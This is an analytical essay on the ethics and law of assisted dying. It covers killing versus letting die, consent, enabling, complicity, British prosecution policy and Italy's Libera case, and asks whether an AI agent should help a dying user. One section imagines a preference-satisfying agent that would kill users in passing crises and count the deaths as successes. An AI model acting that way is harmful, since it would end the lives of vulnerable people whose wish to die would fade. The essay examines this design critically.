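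Warren Quinn replied that Rachels had confused how bad an act is when it is unjustified with how hard that kind of act is to justify. The police need less justification than other people to enter a home without the owner's permission, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as anyone else's. In the same way, killing may need a much stronger justification than letting die, even though Smith and Jones, who have no justification, are equally wicked. Quinn's reply applies most directly to Ruth's agent, because there may be good reasons for helping Ruth, and the dispute is over what those reasons can justify.

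### Why killing usually needs a stronger justification

Foot (1977), in *Euthanasia*, explained why killing might be harder to justify than letting someone die. She treated the right to life as a bundle of claims. The main claim is on everybody not to interfere in ways that threaten one's life. Claims to help are narrower and hold against people who have taken on a duty to give it, such as doctors, firefighters and bodyguards. Similarly, if someone owns a parking space, everyone else must keep out of it, but normally nobody has to clear it when it snows.

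According to Foot, killing and letting die can violate two different virtues. Justice concerns what people owe one another, and charity is attachment to the good of others. Smith acts unjustly because he has no right to push the child under, while Jones, who lets the child drown, shows a glaring lack of charity. Rachels chose a case in which both virtues require the same thing, so the distinction makes no practical difference.

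In Foot's example, a retreating army has to abandon its wounded to starvation or a cruel enemy, and one of the wounded men demands to be left alive. His comrades have no right to kill him, even if a quick death would be better for him, but whether they should give him a drug that would prolong his life is a separate question. This is a reply to Rachels's argument from suffering, since an act can be kinder than the alternative and still infringe a right. The reply is weaker for Rachels's own patient, who has asked to die.

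Quinn based the stronger right on the authority that people have over their own bodies. A body belongs to someone only if their decisions about it can stand even when others have greater needs. Woollard develops this idea in terms of imposition. Daniel's body would be at other people's disposal if they could harm him whenever it would do more good than harm. The same would be true of his body and his time if he had to prevent every harm he could. For his body to belong to him, there must be a strong constraint against doing harm and only a limited duty to prevent it.

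All these explanations depend on what the person wants. The wounded soldier wants to live, which is why his comrades must not kill him. An imposition, in Woollard's sense, goes against the wishes of the person who suffers it. If Ruth sincerely asks her agent to end her life, it is hard to see how the agent would be taking over something that belongs to her.

### What a request can change

Foot drew the same conclusion. She saw no reason why people could not waive the right to life, or at least release others from some of the duties it creates, as an owner can let someone destroy his property. If a person wants to live, or nobody knows what he wants, killing him for his own good is always unjust, but letting him die is unjust only if the helper owes him care. If he sincerely asks to die, neither killing him nor letting him die is unjust.

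Charity may still be a reason to refuse the request. The person may be wrong to think his disease is incurable, his state of mind may improve, or he may want to die only to spare his family. But these doubts do not make killing worse than letting die. A friend who thinks Ruth is making a mistake has the same reason to try to save her as to refuse to kill her.

A waiver also covers only what the person has agreed to. Foot observed that someone who gives permission is likely to specify who may kill him, when, and how. If Ruth agreed in March that her doctor could help her die in June, that agreement does not cover her agent helping her tonight.

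*The Philosopher's Brief* (Dworkin, Nagel and colleagues, 1996) took the argument to the US Supreme Court. Its six signatories, including John Rawls and Robert Nozick, disagreed about much else but accepted that how a doctor brings about a death can matter a great deal when the patient does not want to die. A doctor may give a scarce organ to one patient even though another will die without it, but may not kill a patient for his organs.

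They denied that this is because killing is an act and withholding the organ is an omission. It would be just as wrong for a doctor to let an injured patient bleed to death in order to take his organs. Either way, the doctor violates the patient's rights by aiming at a death the patient does not want. When the patient does want to die, it makes no sense to appeal to his right not to be killed. The patient may see ending treatment and supplying help to die as two means to the same end, and the doctor may have the same intention in both.

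Foot could explain the case of the bleeding patient differently, by saying that his doctor owes him treatment. Her account and the brief differ on why killing is usually wrong, but both hold that a sincere request removes the objection based on the right to life. That agreement makes the conclusion more secure than either argument would on its own.

The brief leaves one difference in place, since patients can compel a doctor to stop treatment but, as Lord Sumption also said, can't compel one to help them die. At most they have a right to the help of a willing doctor. If this is correct, Ruth's request may mean that her agent would not wrong her by killing her, but it doesn't follow that the agent must kill her or that its developer must make it able to.

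Killing and letting die also differ when the request to die is not valid. Suppose a nineteen-year-old in crisis writes to the agent and sounds as calm as Ruth. His request cancels none of his rights, so if the agent killed him, it would infringe his claim to be left alone, whatever it believed about his wishes. If the agent merely failed to save him, it might infringe no right unless somebody owed him help, though the failure could still be a terrible wrong. Foot allowed that people might one day presume that a dying patient would not want doctors to keep him alive beyond a certain point, but she thought nobody could presume that he would want to be killed.

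The brief answers that the same mistakes can occur in decisions to end treatment. A patient on life support may also be depressed, misinformed or under pressure from relatives. The risk may be greater there, because doctors sometimes act on instructions the patient wrote years earlier and no longer agrees with. States deal with such risks by requiring examinations and second opinions, and the philosophers saw no reason similar procedures should fail for assisted suicide.

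This is a good answer about how likely mistakes are, but caution has different consequences in the two cases. Keeping Ruth on a ventilator against her will would be an assault, whereas declining to kill her would infringe none of her rights if she has a claim only on willing helpers. Society therefore has a stronger reason to tolerate some mistakes about ending treatment than about killing. Even so, caution can do harm. Dworkin and colleagues consider it a terrible injury when the law forces competent people to go on living in a condition they find intolerable.

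### Whether the right to life can be waived

The argument from consent fails if people cannot waive their right to life. *Is Human Dignity the Ground of Human Rights?* describes rights as assets, which is why a person can normally waive one that makes her worse off. It then considers why anyone should be entitled to such assets. A common answer, often attributed to Immanuel Kant, is that each person has an incomparable value, called dignity. If people's rights come from their dignity, dignity itself may not be an asset they can give up.

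In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, David Velleman uses this idea against the brief, which he thinks relies on two principles. The first is that a person may shorten her life to make it better on the whole, and the second is that others should normally defer to her judgment about her own good. Velleman accepts the second. Baker (2022), in an outline of the argument, quotes him as holding that respect for autonomy may require deference even to a judgment that seems mistaken.

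He rejects the first principle. Relief from suffering is good for Ruth, but he argues that what is good for her matters only because she matters. Nobody, including Ruth, can therefore weigh the relief against her own value and find that she is worth less. Ending her life to relieve her suffering would sacrifice the person who made the relief worth having.

Critics can reply that caring about a person for her own sake largely means caring how her life goes for her. If Ruth's life has become a torment, it is hard to see how prolonging it against her wishes honours her. Kantians will object that this treats Ruth as a container for welfare, but they must then explain what respect for her requires when it no longer benefits her in any way she can recognise.

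Velleman accepts some exceptions. Kerstein, in *Dignity, Dementia and Death*, quotes his view that respecting something with dignity can sometimes require destroying it, when it would otherwise deteriorate in ways that offend against its value. But Velleman thinks that the conditions that destroy a person's dignity usually also impair her ability to decide. The result is odd in Ruth's case, because her ability to decide makes her request as clear as a request can be, but also suggests that her dignity is intact and that granting the request would be wrong.

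Even if Velleman is right, his argument gives little reason to think the distinction between killing and letting die matters here. He objects to ending a life for the benefits of ending it. Ruth could do that either by refusing a ventilator or by asking her agent to kill her.

The religious version holds that life belongs to God. Thomas Aquinas compared a person who commits suicide to someone who wrongs a master by killing his slave. On this view Ruth is more like a tenant than an owner, and a tenant cannot permit anyone to demolish the house. This version fits the distinction better than Kant's because a tenant who may not demolish a house may still be free to skip expensive repairs. Catholic teaching, for example, forbids euthanasia but lets patients refuse burdensome treatment.

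David Hume replied, in his essay *Of Suicide*, that if only God may decide when a life ends, it is also wrong to turn aside a stone falling on one's head. A believer can answer that God allows people to preserve life and forbids them only to destroy it, but this will not persuade someone who does not share the belief. Dworkin and colleagues argue that a state may not impose such convictions on its citizens. A company that makes an assistant for people of every faith is not a state, but it would also need a reason to apply one faith's view to all of them.

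Daniel Callahan, who co-founded the Hastings Center for bioethics, raised another difficulty in *When Self-Determination Runs Amok* (1992). Even if Ruth can give up her right not to be killed, he saw no obvious way for her right over her own life to give someone else a right to take it. Societies forbid slavery and duelling even when everyone involved consents. The best reply is that consent often gives other people permissions they would lack without it. A surgeon may cut into a consenting patient, which would otherwise be assault. Slavery is a poor comparison because the slave lives on under someone else's control. Still, Callahan was right that permission alone is not a reason to act. Foot would agree, since on her view whoever helps must also believe that death is good for the person who asks.

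### Cause and intention

Callahan also defended the distinction by arguing that the cause of death is different. If a doctor withholds a treatment from a healthy person, nothing happens. If the doctor withholds it from someone with a fatal disease that it would hold back, the disease kills them. A direct act of killing would kill either person. He thought that Rachels had confused causing a death with being to blame for it. A doctor can deserve blame for letting a patient die of a disease, but the disease is still the cause of death.

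Three doctors and three dying patients challenged New York's ban on assisting suicide, and a federal appeals court struck it down. The court reasoned that patients on life support could hasten their deaths by having it removed, while others in the same condition could not, simply because no machine was keeping them alive. This argument is close to Rachels's complaint about the blocked intestine. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997).

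The Court gave two reasons for treating the practices differently. First, a patient who refuses treatment dies of the underlying disease, whereas a patient who takes a drug prescribed to end her life dies from the drug. Second, a doctor who stops treatment may intend only to respect the patient's wishes and end useless treatment, while a doctor who assists a suicide must intend the patient's death. The Court said that a doctor who gives pain relief knowing it may hasten death may likewise intend only to relieve the pain.

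The argument about intention has exceptions in both directions. The brief points out that some doctors end life support because the patient wants to die and they think death is in the patient's interest. The Court conceded in a footnote that the intentions need not always differ. Kamm describes an opposite case, in which a doctor gives a patient pain relief, certain that it will soon kill him, but would give it even if it were not lethal. The doctor doesn't intend the death, but the drug causes it, so Kamm counts this as killing. Intention may well matter morally, but it does not reliably distinguish killing from letting die.

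Rachels's answer to the argument about causes is stronger. People are reluctant to cause someone's death because death is normally a great evil. That reason no longer applies if everyone involved has decided that death would be no worse for this patient than continued life. But the decision has to be right, and if Ruth's agent has misread her, the reason still applies in full.

Someone can also accept the Court's account of the causes and still support assisted suicide. In *In Defense of “Physician-Assisted Suicide”*, Fox and Braswell (2024) disagree about the practice, which one supports and the other opposes. But both say that the patient's own action, with a doctor's help, causes the death, and that the disease does not. They think the label "medical aid in dying" hides this. If supporters admit it, they can defend the patient's choice openly instead of attributing the death to nature.

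The Court only had to decide whether New York had a rational basis for its law, an easy test for a state to pass. Its decision therefore shows that a legislature may treat the two practices differently, but not that one is morally worse. Some of the Court's other reasons concerned the effects of allowing assisted suicide in general, such as pressure on vulnerable people and a possible slide towards euthanasia.

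### When having the choice is a burden

Velleman's second argument concerns this kind of pressure. In *Against the Right to Die* (first published in 1992), he assumes that patients never make mistakes and choose death only when it is best for them. He argues that offering them the choice can still harm them.

His argument starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how having an option can make people worse off. A night cashier is better off if he cannot open the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. If he can open it and a robber holds a gun to him, opening it is his best choice, but he would still prefer never to have had the option.

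Most people stay alive by default, and nobody expects them to explain why. If a doctor offers a patient death, staying alive becomes the patient's choice, and others may expect him to justify it. That can be hard for someone who is ill and dependent. His family's company may be most of what he has left, and he may fear losing it if they find his choice to live unreasonable. He can feel pressure to die even if they never encourage him to, because he can guess how much of a burden his care is.

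Suppose life without the offer of an assisted death is worth ten to him, life after turning the offer down is worth four, and an assisted death is worth five. He accepts the offer, and he is right to do so, but he would have had ten if nobody had made it.

Many people who ask to die think about the burden on others. Schüklenk (2024), in *Rethinking Assisted Dying*, cites a Belgian study in which about 40 per cent of those who requested euthanasia did not want to become a burden on their families, and reports a similar share in Canada. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, a social worker who works with elderly and chronically ill people wrote that legal assisted suicide would add to the pressure on them to "bow out". Fox and Braswell describe a related objection from disability-rights advocates, who say that society tries to prevent suicide in able-bodied people but offers help with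 it to people who are ill or disabled, some of whom want to die because they lack decent care.

These observations show that the pressure exists, but not how much of it comes from the option itself, since ill people can feel like burdens under any law. Symons and Chua (2019) conclude in *‘Alive by default’* that assessing the harms of legalisation requires more research on such burdens.

The philosopher Dan Brock objected that patients already have the option of dying by refusing treatment. Velleman agrees that this option may be just as harmful, but he thinks society must put up with the harm because forcing treatment on people is assault. He would put up with the harms of euthanasia too if people had a moral right to end their lives, but he denies that they do, for the Kantian reasons above. Anyone who rejects those reasons can accept everything he says about burdens and still think Ruth's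 claim outweighs them.

Dworkin and colleagues add that dying people have a right to hear what their relatives think and to act on it, and that a criminal law that forbids doctors to help puts dying people under more pressure than any relative could. Schüklenk observes that people usually call it noble to make a sacrifice for one's family.

Velleman concludes that the law should at most permit doctors to help patients die, and never require it. Whether offering this help will harm a patient depends on details of the patient's relationships that no general rule can capture. He would prefer to leave the matter to individual doctors, with as little public policy as possible.

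An AI agent can't easily work this way. Ruth has already raised the subject, so answering her would not take away her chance of staying alive by default. But the same program may run in millions of homes, and if people know that it helps with such requests, every ill or dependent user has in effect been offered that help. It would be worse still if the agent mentioned assisted death to a user who had not asked about it.

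### An agent that only satisfies preferences

Suppose a developer built Ruth's agent only to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. The agent would rank its options by how well their outcomes satisfied those preferences. If Ruth would die at the same moment and in the same way whether the agent killed her or let her die, the two options would rank equally. If she wanted to die and killing her would bring her death sooner, killing her would rank higher. The difference between killing and letting die would matter only if somebody had a preference about it, for instance if Ruth wanted her disease to take its course.

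This way of choosing is consequentialist, and consequentialists hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it. When the request is as clear as Ruth's, the agent might reach the same answer as Foot, but it would grant other requests far too readily.

If the agent went by what people want now, it would grant the request of someone in an acute crisis, even though the wish might fade within hours. It would even count the death as a success, because a dead person has no preferences left to frustrate, even if he would have been glad to be alive next week. It would also grant requests that came from a treatable depression, a mistaken diagnosis or a lack of help at home.

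Counting everyone's preferences would make matters worse. Foot warned that many people badly want to be rid of their elderly relatives. An agent that weighed the heirs' wishes along with the patient's would treat their impatience for his death as a reason to help him die.

The obvious fix is to count only informed and lasting preferences. Schüklenk takes a similar view of interfering with a suicide. He thinks interference can be defensible if the person would probably regret the decision later, because it protects their long-term autonomy. If they would remain committed to dying, he thinks it only prolongs their suffering.

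The repaired agent would have to estimate whether a person's wish to die was settled or would pass. Suppose it treats killing someone whose wish would have passed as twenty times as bad as failing to help someone whose wish is settled. It would then kill whenever it was more than about 95 per cent sure that the wish was settled. If it received a thousand requests and was 96 per cent sure about each, it would grant them all. Even if its estimates were accurate, about forty of the people it killed would have come to want to live.

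Better estimates would reduce that number, but a preference would still not be permission. Suppose Ruth had never asked to die, and the agent inferred from seven months of her letters that she wanted to. If it were sure enough, it would have enough reason to kill her. On Foot's view, however, Ruth would not have waived her right to life, so the agent would infringe that right by killing her, even if it had read her wishes correctly.

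## Helping, enabling and not preventing

Ruth may not need anyone to kill her. Her agent could complete her application, arrange a journey or obtain what she needs to die, and she would perform the last act herself. The agent would then have done more than let her die, because her death would depend partly on its help. But it would not have killed her, because she would still have had to decide whether to go on after it had finished.

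### The person's own act

Lawyers say that a free act by another person breaks the chain of causation. Suppose a woman lends her neighbour a car and he deliberately drives it through a rival's fence. The fence would still be standing if she had not lent the car, but only he destroyed it. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the best-known account of this principle, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that the later act must be free, deliberate and informed. If the woman had falsely told her neighbour that the owner wanted the fence knocked down, the damage would be more her doing than his.

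The reasoning is that a push makes a cart roll, whereas a loan only gives the neighbour an opportunity he can choose whether to use. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied the principle to a man who had supplied a drug to another adult, who freely chose to take it and died. The court held that the supplier was not guilty of manslaughter.

The principle fails if the person who performs the last act is pressured, deceived or unable to decide. Suppose Ruth's nephew, who will inherit her house, falsely tells her that the local hospice has closed, so she applies for an assisted death and goes through with it. She performed the last act, but because he deceived her, her death is partly his doing. The same would be true if he had threatened to abandon her. A nineteen-year-old in crisis may act deliberately and still be unable to see any alternative. Someone who supplied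 what he needed would be much closer to killing him than Ruth's helper would be to killing her.

The principle gives a yes or no answer, but freedom comes in degrees. It would be strange if Ruth's agent turned from a helper into a killer because her mood dropped slightly one evening. It seems better to say that the freer the person's choice, the less the death is the helper's doing. The principle also leaves open whether the help was wrong. A dealer who sells a gun to a man who has said he will murder someone does not commit the murder, but he is plainly to blame for the sale.

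### Enabling as a third category

Barry and Øverland's account covers this kind of help, because they treat removing a barrier as enabling harm, which is distinct from doing or allowing it. Woollard (2019) explains in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* that they ask whether the harm came about through something the person did, and whether a complete causal process runs from that action to the harm. If Sue pushes a cart that rolls downhill and injures Bill, both answers are yes, and she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she fails to put a rock in its way, both answers are no, and she allows harm. If she takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart, they say she enables the harm, because she has acted but did not set the cart moving.

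They also count supplying the means as enabling. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) gives the example of a rich country that sells arms to a dictator, who uses them to terrorise his people. He considers this a particularly problematic way to contribute to harm because the seller knows what the arms are for. Ruth's agent would therefore enable her death by obtaining what she needs. It would also do so by completing her application, and perhaps by explaining the law, if that led her to apply.

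In simple physical cases, Barry and Øverland describe a complete process as one that transfers or releases energy, as when someone pulls away the rock that holds a parked cart in place. Woollard objects that a registrar can marry a couple, and a donor can send money by online banking, through an unbroken sequence that has little to do with energy. Her objection matters especially for an AI agent, because most of what it does resembles the bank transfer. If an agent's command set off a chain of automatic approvals that ended in a death, the sequence would be complete however little energy the command used. The sequence in Ruth's application is incomplete because she and her doctors still have decisions to make.

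Barry thinks enabling is worse than allowing because enablers "give rise to cost", meaning that someone suffers a loss they would have escaped without the enabler. A man whom Sue injured by removing the rock can complain that he would have been fine without her, but a man she merely failed to rescue can't. Ruth has no such complaint if she is right that death is better for her than the months she has left. The nineteen-year-old's parents could make the complaint on his behalf. If an agent submitted the same form for Ruth and for him, it would enable both deaths, but only his would clearly be a loss that its help had brought about.

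Some evidence suggests that people recognise this third category. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014) asked 240 Americans to classify cases like Sue's, with thirty people reading each version. When a man removed the rock and could not have known that someone would be hurt, nineteen of the thirty called it enabling. When he knew, eleven called it enabling and ten called it doing harm. But sixteen of thirty also chose "enabling" for a man who unknowingly pushed the cart, which is doing harm on Barry and Øverland's own account. People apparently use the word partly as a milder name for harm that is nobody's fault, which may benefit a company that describes its agent as having merely enabled a death.

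### How much a helper contributes

Enabling covers everything from explaining a statute to obtaining what a death requires, so it says little about how serious a particular piece of help is. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) offers a way to grade it. According to Lepora and Goodin, a helper's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how far the helper is responsible for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Joseph Reagle's notes on the book, *What is complicity?*, give their formula, which in simpler letters is:

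Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R stands for responsibility, B for the badness of the wrong, C for the contribution and S for shared purpose. Suppose a human assistant completes the application that Ruth makes because of her nephew's lie. If the assistant could not have discovered the lie, R is zero and so is the blame. If a letter from the hospice had been lying on his desk, he could have known. Lepora and Goodin hold that knowledge is enough for complicity, even if the helper has a different purpose. Because S is added separately, a friend of the nephew who wants a share of the house is to blame for taking part even if he contributes almost nothing.

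The size of a contribution depends partly on how essential it is. Lepora and Goodin define its "centrality" as the probability-weighted share of possible routes to the wrong on which the contribution is necessary. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Ruth's application will be submitted through the assistant, a 30 per cent chance that the nephew will complete it and a 10 per cent chance that a neighbour will. If the assistant's work is necessary only on the first route, its centrality is 0.6. A contribution also counts for more if it comes later in the causal chain or is harder to reverse.

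The formula doesn't directly apply to Ruth's real request. In their summary of the book, Lepora and Goodin define complicity as contributing to a wrong that someone else commits, so if Ruth does nothing wrong by choosing a lawful death, nobody can be complicit in it. The nineteen-year-old is not a wrongdoer either, at least not in the way the nephew is. But the measures of contribution are still useful, because how much a helper adds to a terrible outcome matters even if nobody intended a wrong.

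By these measures, explaining the law contributes least. Ruth can hear the explanation and do nothing, and she could easily have found it elsewhere. Completing the application brings the death closer, but doctors still have to assess her, and she can withdraw. Booking travel to a lawful clinic is similar, since she can cancel the trip and the clinic can turn her away. If the agent obtains what is needed and hands it over, the only step left is Ruth's own act.

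Supplying the means directly is therefore the largest of the four steps, because the other three leave room for someone else to examine the request. If the agent has mistaken a person in crisis for someone like Ruth, an application at least sends that person to doctors who may notice the mistake. An application can also strengthen a wish that would otherwise have faded. But an agent that supplies the means directly removes the only checks that could make up for its limited view of the person.

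### What British law counts as assistance

Assisted dying is still illegal throughout the UK. The House of Commons passed a bill for England and Wales in June 2025, but members of the House of Lords proposed more than 1,200 amendments. *Time runs out for assisted dying bill for England and Wales* (WTOP News, April 2026) reported that the bill was about to run out of time, a month after the Scottish Parliament had rejected its own bill. In September, the Commons voted down an almost identical bill by 286 to 270, according to *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

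Two Crown dependencies, which are not part of the UK, have legalised assisted dying. Jersey's law received royal assent in July 2026, and Curphey (2026), in *Assisted dying has been legalised in the first jurisdiction*, reports that the service should begin in late 2027. The Isle of Man's law followed in October, and Christian Today's *Isle of Man assisted suicide bill receives Royal Assent* reports that its service could begin in April 2028 at the earliest.

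In England and Wales, the Suicide Act 1961 makes it a crime to encourage or assist a suicide, with a maximum sentence of fourteen years. The same Act abolished the crime of suicide, so a helper can go to prison for contributing to something that is not itself an offence and that the state may have no right to prevent. Without a separate offence, many helpers would commit no crime, because they do not kill anyone and there is no crime for them to be accessories to. Scotland has no such offence, but in 2015 its chief prosecutor told members of the Scottish Parliament that he would treat assistance as the deliberate killing of another person. No court has settled whether that is right, and his view is hard to reconcile with the principle that a person's free act breaks the causal chain between earlier acts and the result.

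No statute lists the acts that count as assistance, so the BMA advises doctors to avoid eight kinds of act. Advising a patient on medicines for a planned suicide is an obvious one. Others are much more remote from the death, such as suggesting suicide abroad as an option, providing literature about assisting suicide, or putting the patient in touch with an organisation that promotes assisted dying. The last of the eight is helping with any other part of the planning. If Ruth lived in Leeds, her doctor could do very little of what she might ask of her agent.

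| The help | What must still happen before a death | Advice to a doctor in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the law | Ruth applies, doctors assess her, and she performs the last act | Explain that assisting is a crime, and go no further |
| Completing an application to a clinic abroad | The clinic assesses her, she travels, and she performs the last act | Avoid, as help with planning |
| Booking the journey | She travels, the clinic agrees, and she performs the last act | Avoid, since helping someone travel for this purpose is a crime |
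| Obtaining what is needed | She performs the last act | Avoid |

The advice is cautious and goes further than prosecutors have in practice. As of the guidance in January 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for accompanying a person abroad to die. Doctors may still discuss a patient's lawful options, and Lord Sumption said the law does not require them "to keep a patient in ignorance of the truth" in case the truth encourages suicide.

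Prosecutors in England and Wales decide whether a case of assisted suicide is worth bringing by weighing sixteen factors in favour of prosecution and six against. The factors in favour include giving specific information to a stranger through a website, helping several people who did not know one another, and taking payment from the person who died. The factors against include trying to dissuade the person and giving only minor help. A company that sells an AI agent to millions of strangers could easily meet those three factors in favour. But prosecutors wrote the policy in 2010 with human suspects in mind, and a program cannot be a suspect. The offence also requires an intention to encourage or assist, which would be hard to prove against a company that had trained its model to refuse.

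### Help that is available elsewhere

Much of the help an AI agent can give with an application is easy to find elsewhere. Clinics publish their forms, search engines list flights, and anyone can look up a statute. One could therefore argue that the agent's help matters very little. If it refuses, Ruth's daughter can do the same work in an afternoon, so the refusal only causes delay. Lepora and Goodin's measure of centrality supports this argument, since a contribution becomes less central as other routes become more likely.

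The standard rebuttal is that people can't excuse a wrong by pointing to someone else who would have committed it. In an example by Howard-Snyder, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an SS officer named Franz tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his friend Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz is still a killer, and Hans's readiness doesn't make Franz's crime less serious.

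Barry takes a position between these two. In his example, ten people independently put waste into a river, and Sally, who lives downstream, dies of the poison. Any five loads would have killed her, so none of the ten made a difference. Barry holds each of them responsible, but he thinks it takes less to justify a contribution that makes no difference. Susan, one of the ten, may add her waste if this is the only way to save two other people and she knows that enough of the others will add theirs. She may not add it if her load is needed to kill Sally, or merely to save herself a trip to the town dump.

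Barry's position seems the most plausible for an AI agent, which would normally be enabling a death rather than torturing anyone. If a form is available elsewhere, helping with it may be easier to justify, provided there is a substantial reason to help. Sparing Ruth weeks of exhausting paperwork is such a reason, but making a product more convenient is not.

In many cases the agent's help is also harder to replace than it looks. Coppersmith and colleagues found that an acute suicidal crisis often passes within hours. If a person in crisis has to look elsewhere for help to die, the wish may fade before they find it. Ruth, who can barely move and depends on her agent for her mail and appointments, may have nobody else to ask.

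Prosecutors seem to take almost the opposite view of replaceable help. They are more likely to bring a case if the person who died could physically have done what the helper did. The policy does not explain why, but a plausible reason is that help someone needs because of a disability gives her an option other people already have, whereas unnecessary help suggests that the helper was keen for her to die.

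Whether someone else would help if the agent refused affects only how much depends on the agent's answer, so it can't settle whether the agent should help. If helping Ruth is good, it matters less that her agent does it when her daughter would do it equally well. If helping a different person is wrong, doing so is somewhat less serious when somebody else would do it anyway.

### One policy for many people

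A doctor who answers Ruth is deciding about one patient, whereas a developer that chooses how its agent should answer is deciding about everyone who will ask. Suppose 100,000 people a year ask the agent for practical help in dying, and 99 out of 100 would get the same help elsewhere just as quickly. Each answer then has only a 1 per cent chance of making a difference, but the policy makes a difference to 1,000 people a year. The developer therefore can't excuse the policy by pointing out how little each answer matters.

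Those 1,000 people may include some like Ruth, who would lose a lawful choice if the agent refused, and others who would survive a crisis because it refused. The total does not show which group is larger, so a developer needs to know something about who is asking. A doctor deciding about one patient can find that out in person.

Developers might also defend their policies by pointing to one another. If each of three companies offers help because the other two would offer it anyway, each is right that its own refusal would change little. But the help is easy to replace only because all three provide it. Similarly, each person at the river can truthfully say that the others would have killed Sally anyway.

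### Information and encouragement

The Suicide Act covers encouraging and assisting together. Assistance gives someone the means to carry out a decision, while encouragement helps to shape the decision. The more a helper has shaped the decision, the weaker the case for treating the last act as the person's own.

Unlike a printed form, a language model writes its answer for the person who asked, and can easily mix encouragement with the information. If Ruth asks how to apply, it may explain the procedure accurately and add that her decision is brave. Even a warm tone could suggest approval to someone who is looking for it. The BMA tells doctors to keep their own views on assisted dying out of such conversations. A language model that followed this guidance would leave out praise and reassurance about the decision, but still treat Ruth kindly.

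The problem is harder to avoid when the agent writes on Ruth's behalf. Suppose the application asks for her reasons, and the agent turns the few halting lines she dictates into two fluent pages. The doctors may take those pages as evidence of a considered wish, although the agent chose most of the words. Ruth may also become more certain when she reads her reasons expressed better than she could have expressed them. If the applicant were the nineteen-year-old, the agent could make a crisis of a few hours sound like a conviction he had held for years, and so mislead doctors who might otherwise have recognised the crisis. The agent could avoid much of this danger by writing down exactly what the applicant dictates.

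## Who acts when a machine carries out the last step

Ruth can still make small movements, but motor neurone disease will take most of them away. If she can control only her eyes, she will need either a person to perform the last act or a machine she can start by looking at it. Many legal systems would treat the person as a killer and the supplier of the machine as at most a helper. The legal difference therefore depends on whether someone who starts a machine with her eyes has performed the last act herself. Italian courts faced this question in the case of a woman known as Libera.

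### How the case reached the Constitutional Court

Libera, a pseudonym, was a 55-year-old woman from Tuscany whose multiple sclerosis had paralysed her from the neck down. Italian law treats assisting her suicide (Article 580 of the penal code) and killing her with her consent (Article 579) as different crimes. The second carries a sentence of six to fifteen years, as Bucalo (2025) explains in *Una nuova declinazione del diritto del paziente ad autodeterminarsi*.

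In 2019 the Constitutional Court made an exception to article 580 in a case arising from the death of Fabiano Antoniani, who was blind and tetraplegic and had operated a device with his mouth at a Swiss clinic. Helping is not a crime if the person has an irreversible disease, finds the suffering intolerable, can decide freely, and depends on life-sustaining treatment. By 2025 the Court also accepted people who had refused such treatment after doctors recommended it. The public health service must verify these conditions and consult an ethics committee. The exception does not extend to article 579.

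Libera applied to her local health authority in March 2024. It turned her down because she had refused a feeding tube and so was not on life support. According to L'Unione Sarda's *Suicidio assistito con il comando oculare, è morta Libera*, she called it cruel to make her accept an invasive treatment just so she could stop it. The authority reversed its decision after the Constitutional Court broadened the life-support condition that July. But the usual equipment has a button that Libera could not press. She could theoretically have taken the drug another way, but her illness made that risky and she was terrified it would go wrong.

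Libera therefore asked the Florence court to let her doctor perform the last act. The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 132/2025* (2025) sets out the arguments. The Florence court thought article 579 prohibited this, because in an assisted suicide the patient must perform the last act herself. If a doctor performs it, the doctor kills her, however clearly she has consented. But the Florence court doubted that this was constitutional, because two patients with the same disease, suffering and wish would have different rights if only one could still move a finger, and the sickest patients would lose the choice first. Libera's lawyers added that patients who expect to lose the ability to act might feel forced to die sooner than they want.

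The government's lawyers replied that the two crimes differ in who has control. Someone who asks another person to kill her gives up control over how the act unfolds, which matters most if she changes her mind at the last moment. Two other seriously ill people joined the case on the government's side. They wanted to keep sole control over both the decision and the act, and they saw the ban on killing as a protection even if they one day asked to die.

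In July 2025 the Constitutional Court declared the question inadmissible without choosing between these arguments. It found that the Florence court had not searched hard enough for a device that Libera could operate herself. The Florence court had relied on a regional purchasing body and had not consulted any national institution. The Constitutional Court added that Libera had a right to use such a device, and the health service had to provide it, if one could be found within a reasonable time given her suffering.

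Gabriella Luccioli, a retired judge of Italy's highest ordinary court, thinks the Constitutional Court turned the case back towards assisted suicide to avoid ruling on article 579. In *Gli equilibrismi della Corte costituzionale e della giurisprudenza di merito* (2025), she argues that it should have accepted that no device was available and judged article 579 by the standards it had already applied to article 580. Her criticism seems right about the patients who come after Libera. An eye-controlled device removes the inequality only for people who can control their eyes. Someone who loses even that ability has the same complaint Libera had, and the Court has not answered it.

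### What the software required

In October 2025 the Florence court found that existing eye-pointing equipment could be adapted, and gave the health authority fifteen days to supply it. Supplying it took five months. The companies the authority approached backed out, and it had no power to compel them. The judge then appointed the National Research Council, Italy's main public research body, to build the device. In February 2026 its technicians tested it at Libera's home, without the drug, while her doctor and lawyers watched.

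The Tribunale di Firenze (2026), in its order of 17 March, describes a pump controlled by software that recognises eye movements. The software started the pump only after the patient had completed a sequence of confirmations with her eyes. She could stop the procedure at any time before the final activation. The technicians had calibrated the pointer to her eyes.

A sequence of confirmations is safer than a single one because eyes move constantly. Suppose the software would mistake a stray glance for a confirmation one time in fifty. If it required three confirmations and the mistakes were independent, stray glances would complete the sequence once in 125,000 attempts. But a patient who does intend to confirm may have to start again. If the software recognised 95 per cent of her deliberate glances, she would complete all three at the first attempt about 86 per cent of the time.

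The protection disappears if the mistakes are not independent. If the pointer had slipped so that every glance landed on "yes", three confirmations would be no better than one. This is why calibration is so important and a human witness who knows the patient is still useful.

The order does not discuss articles 579 and 580. It treats the procedure as self-administration because the pump would start only after the patient made a conscious and voluntary gesture, and she could stop before the end. The judge had asked the engineers for a device that turned her will into a "free, conscious and unequivocal act". These features answer the government's argument about control. If Libera did nothing before the final confirmation, she would live. Once she gave it, nobody else had to decide anything, so no other person's free act came between hers and her death.

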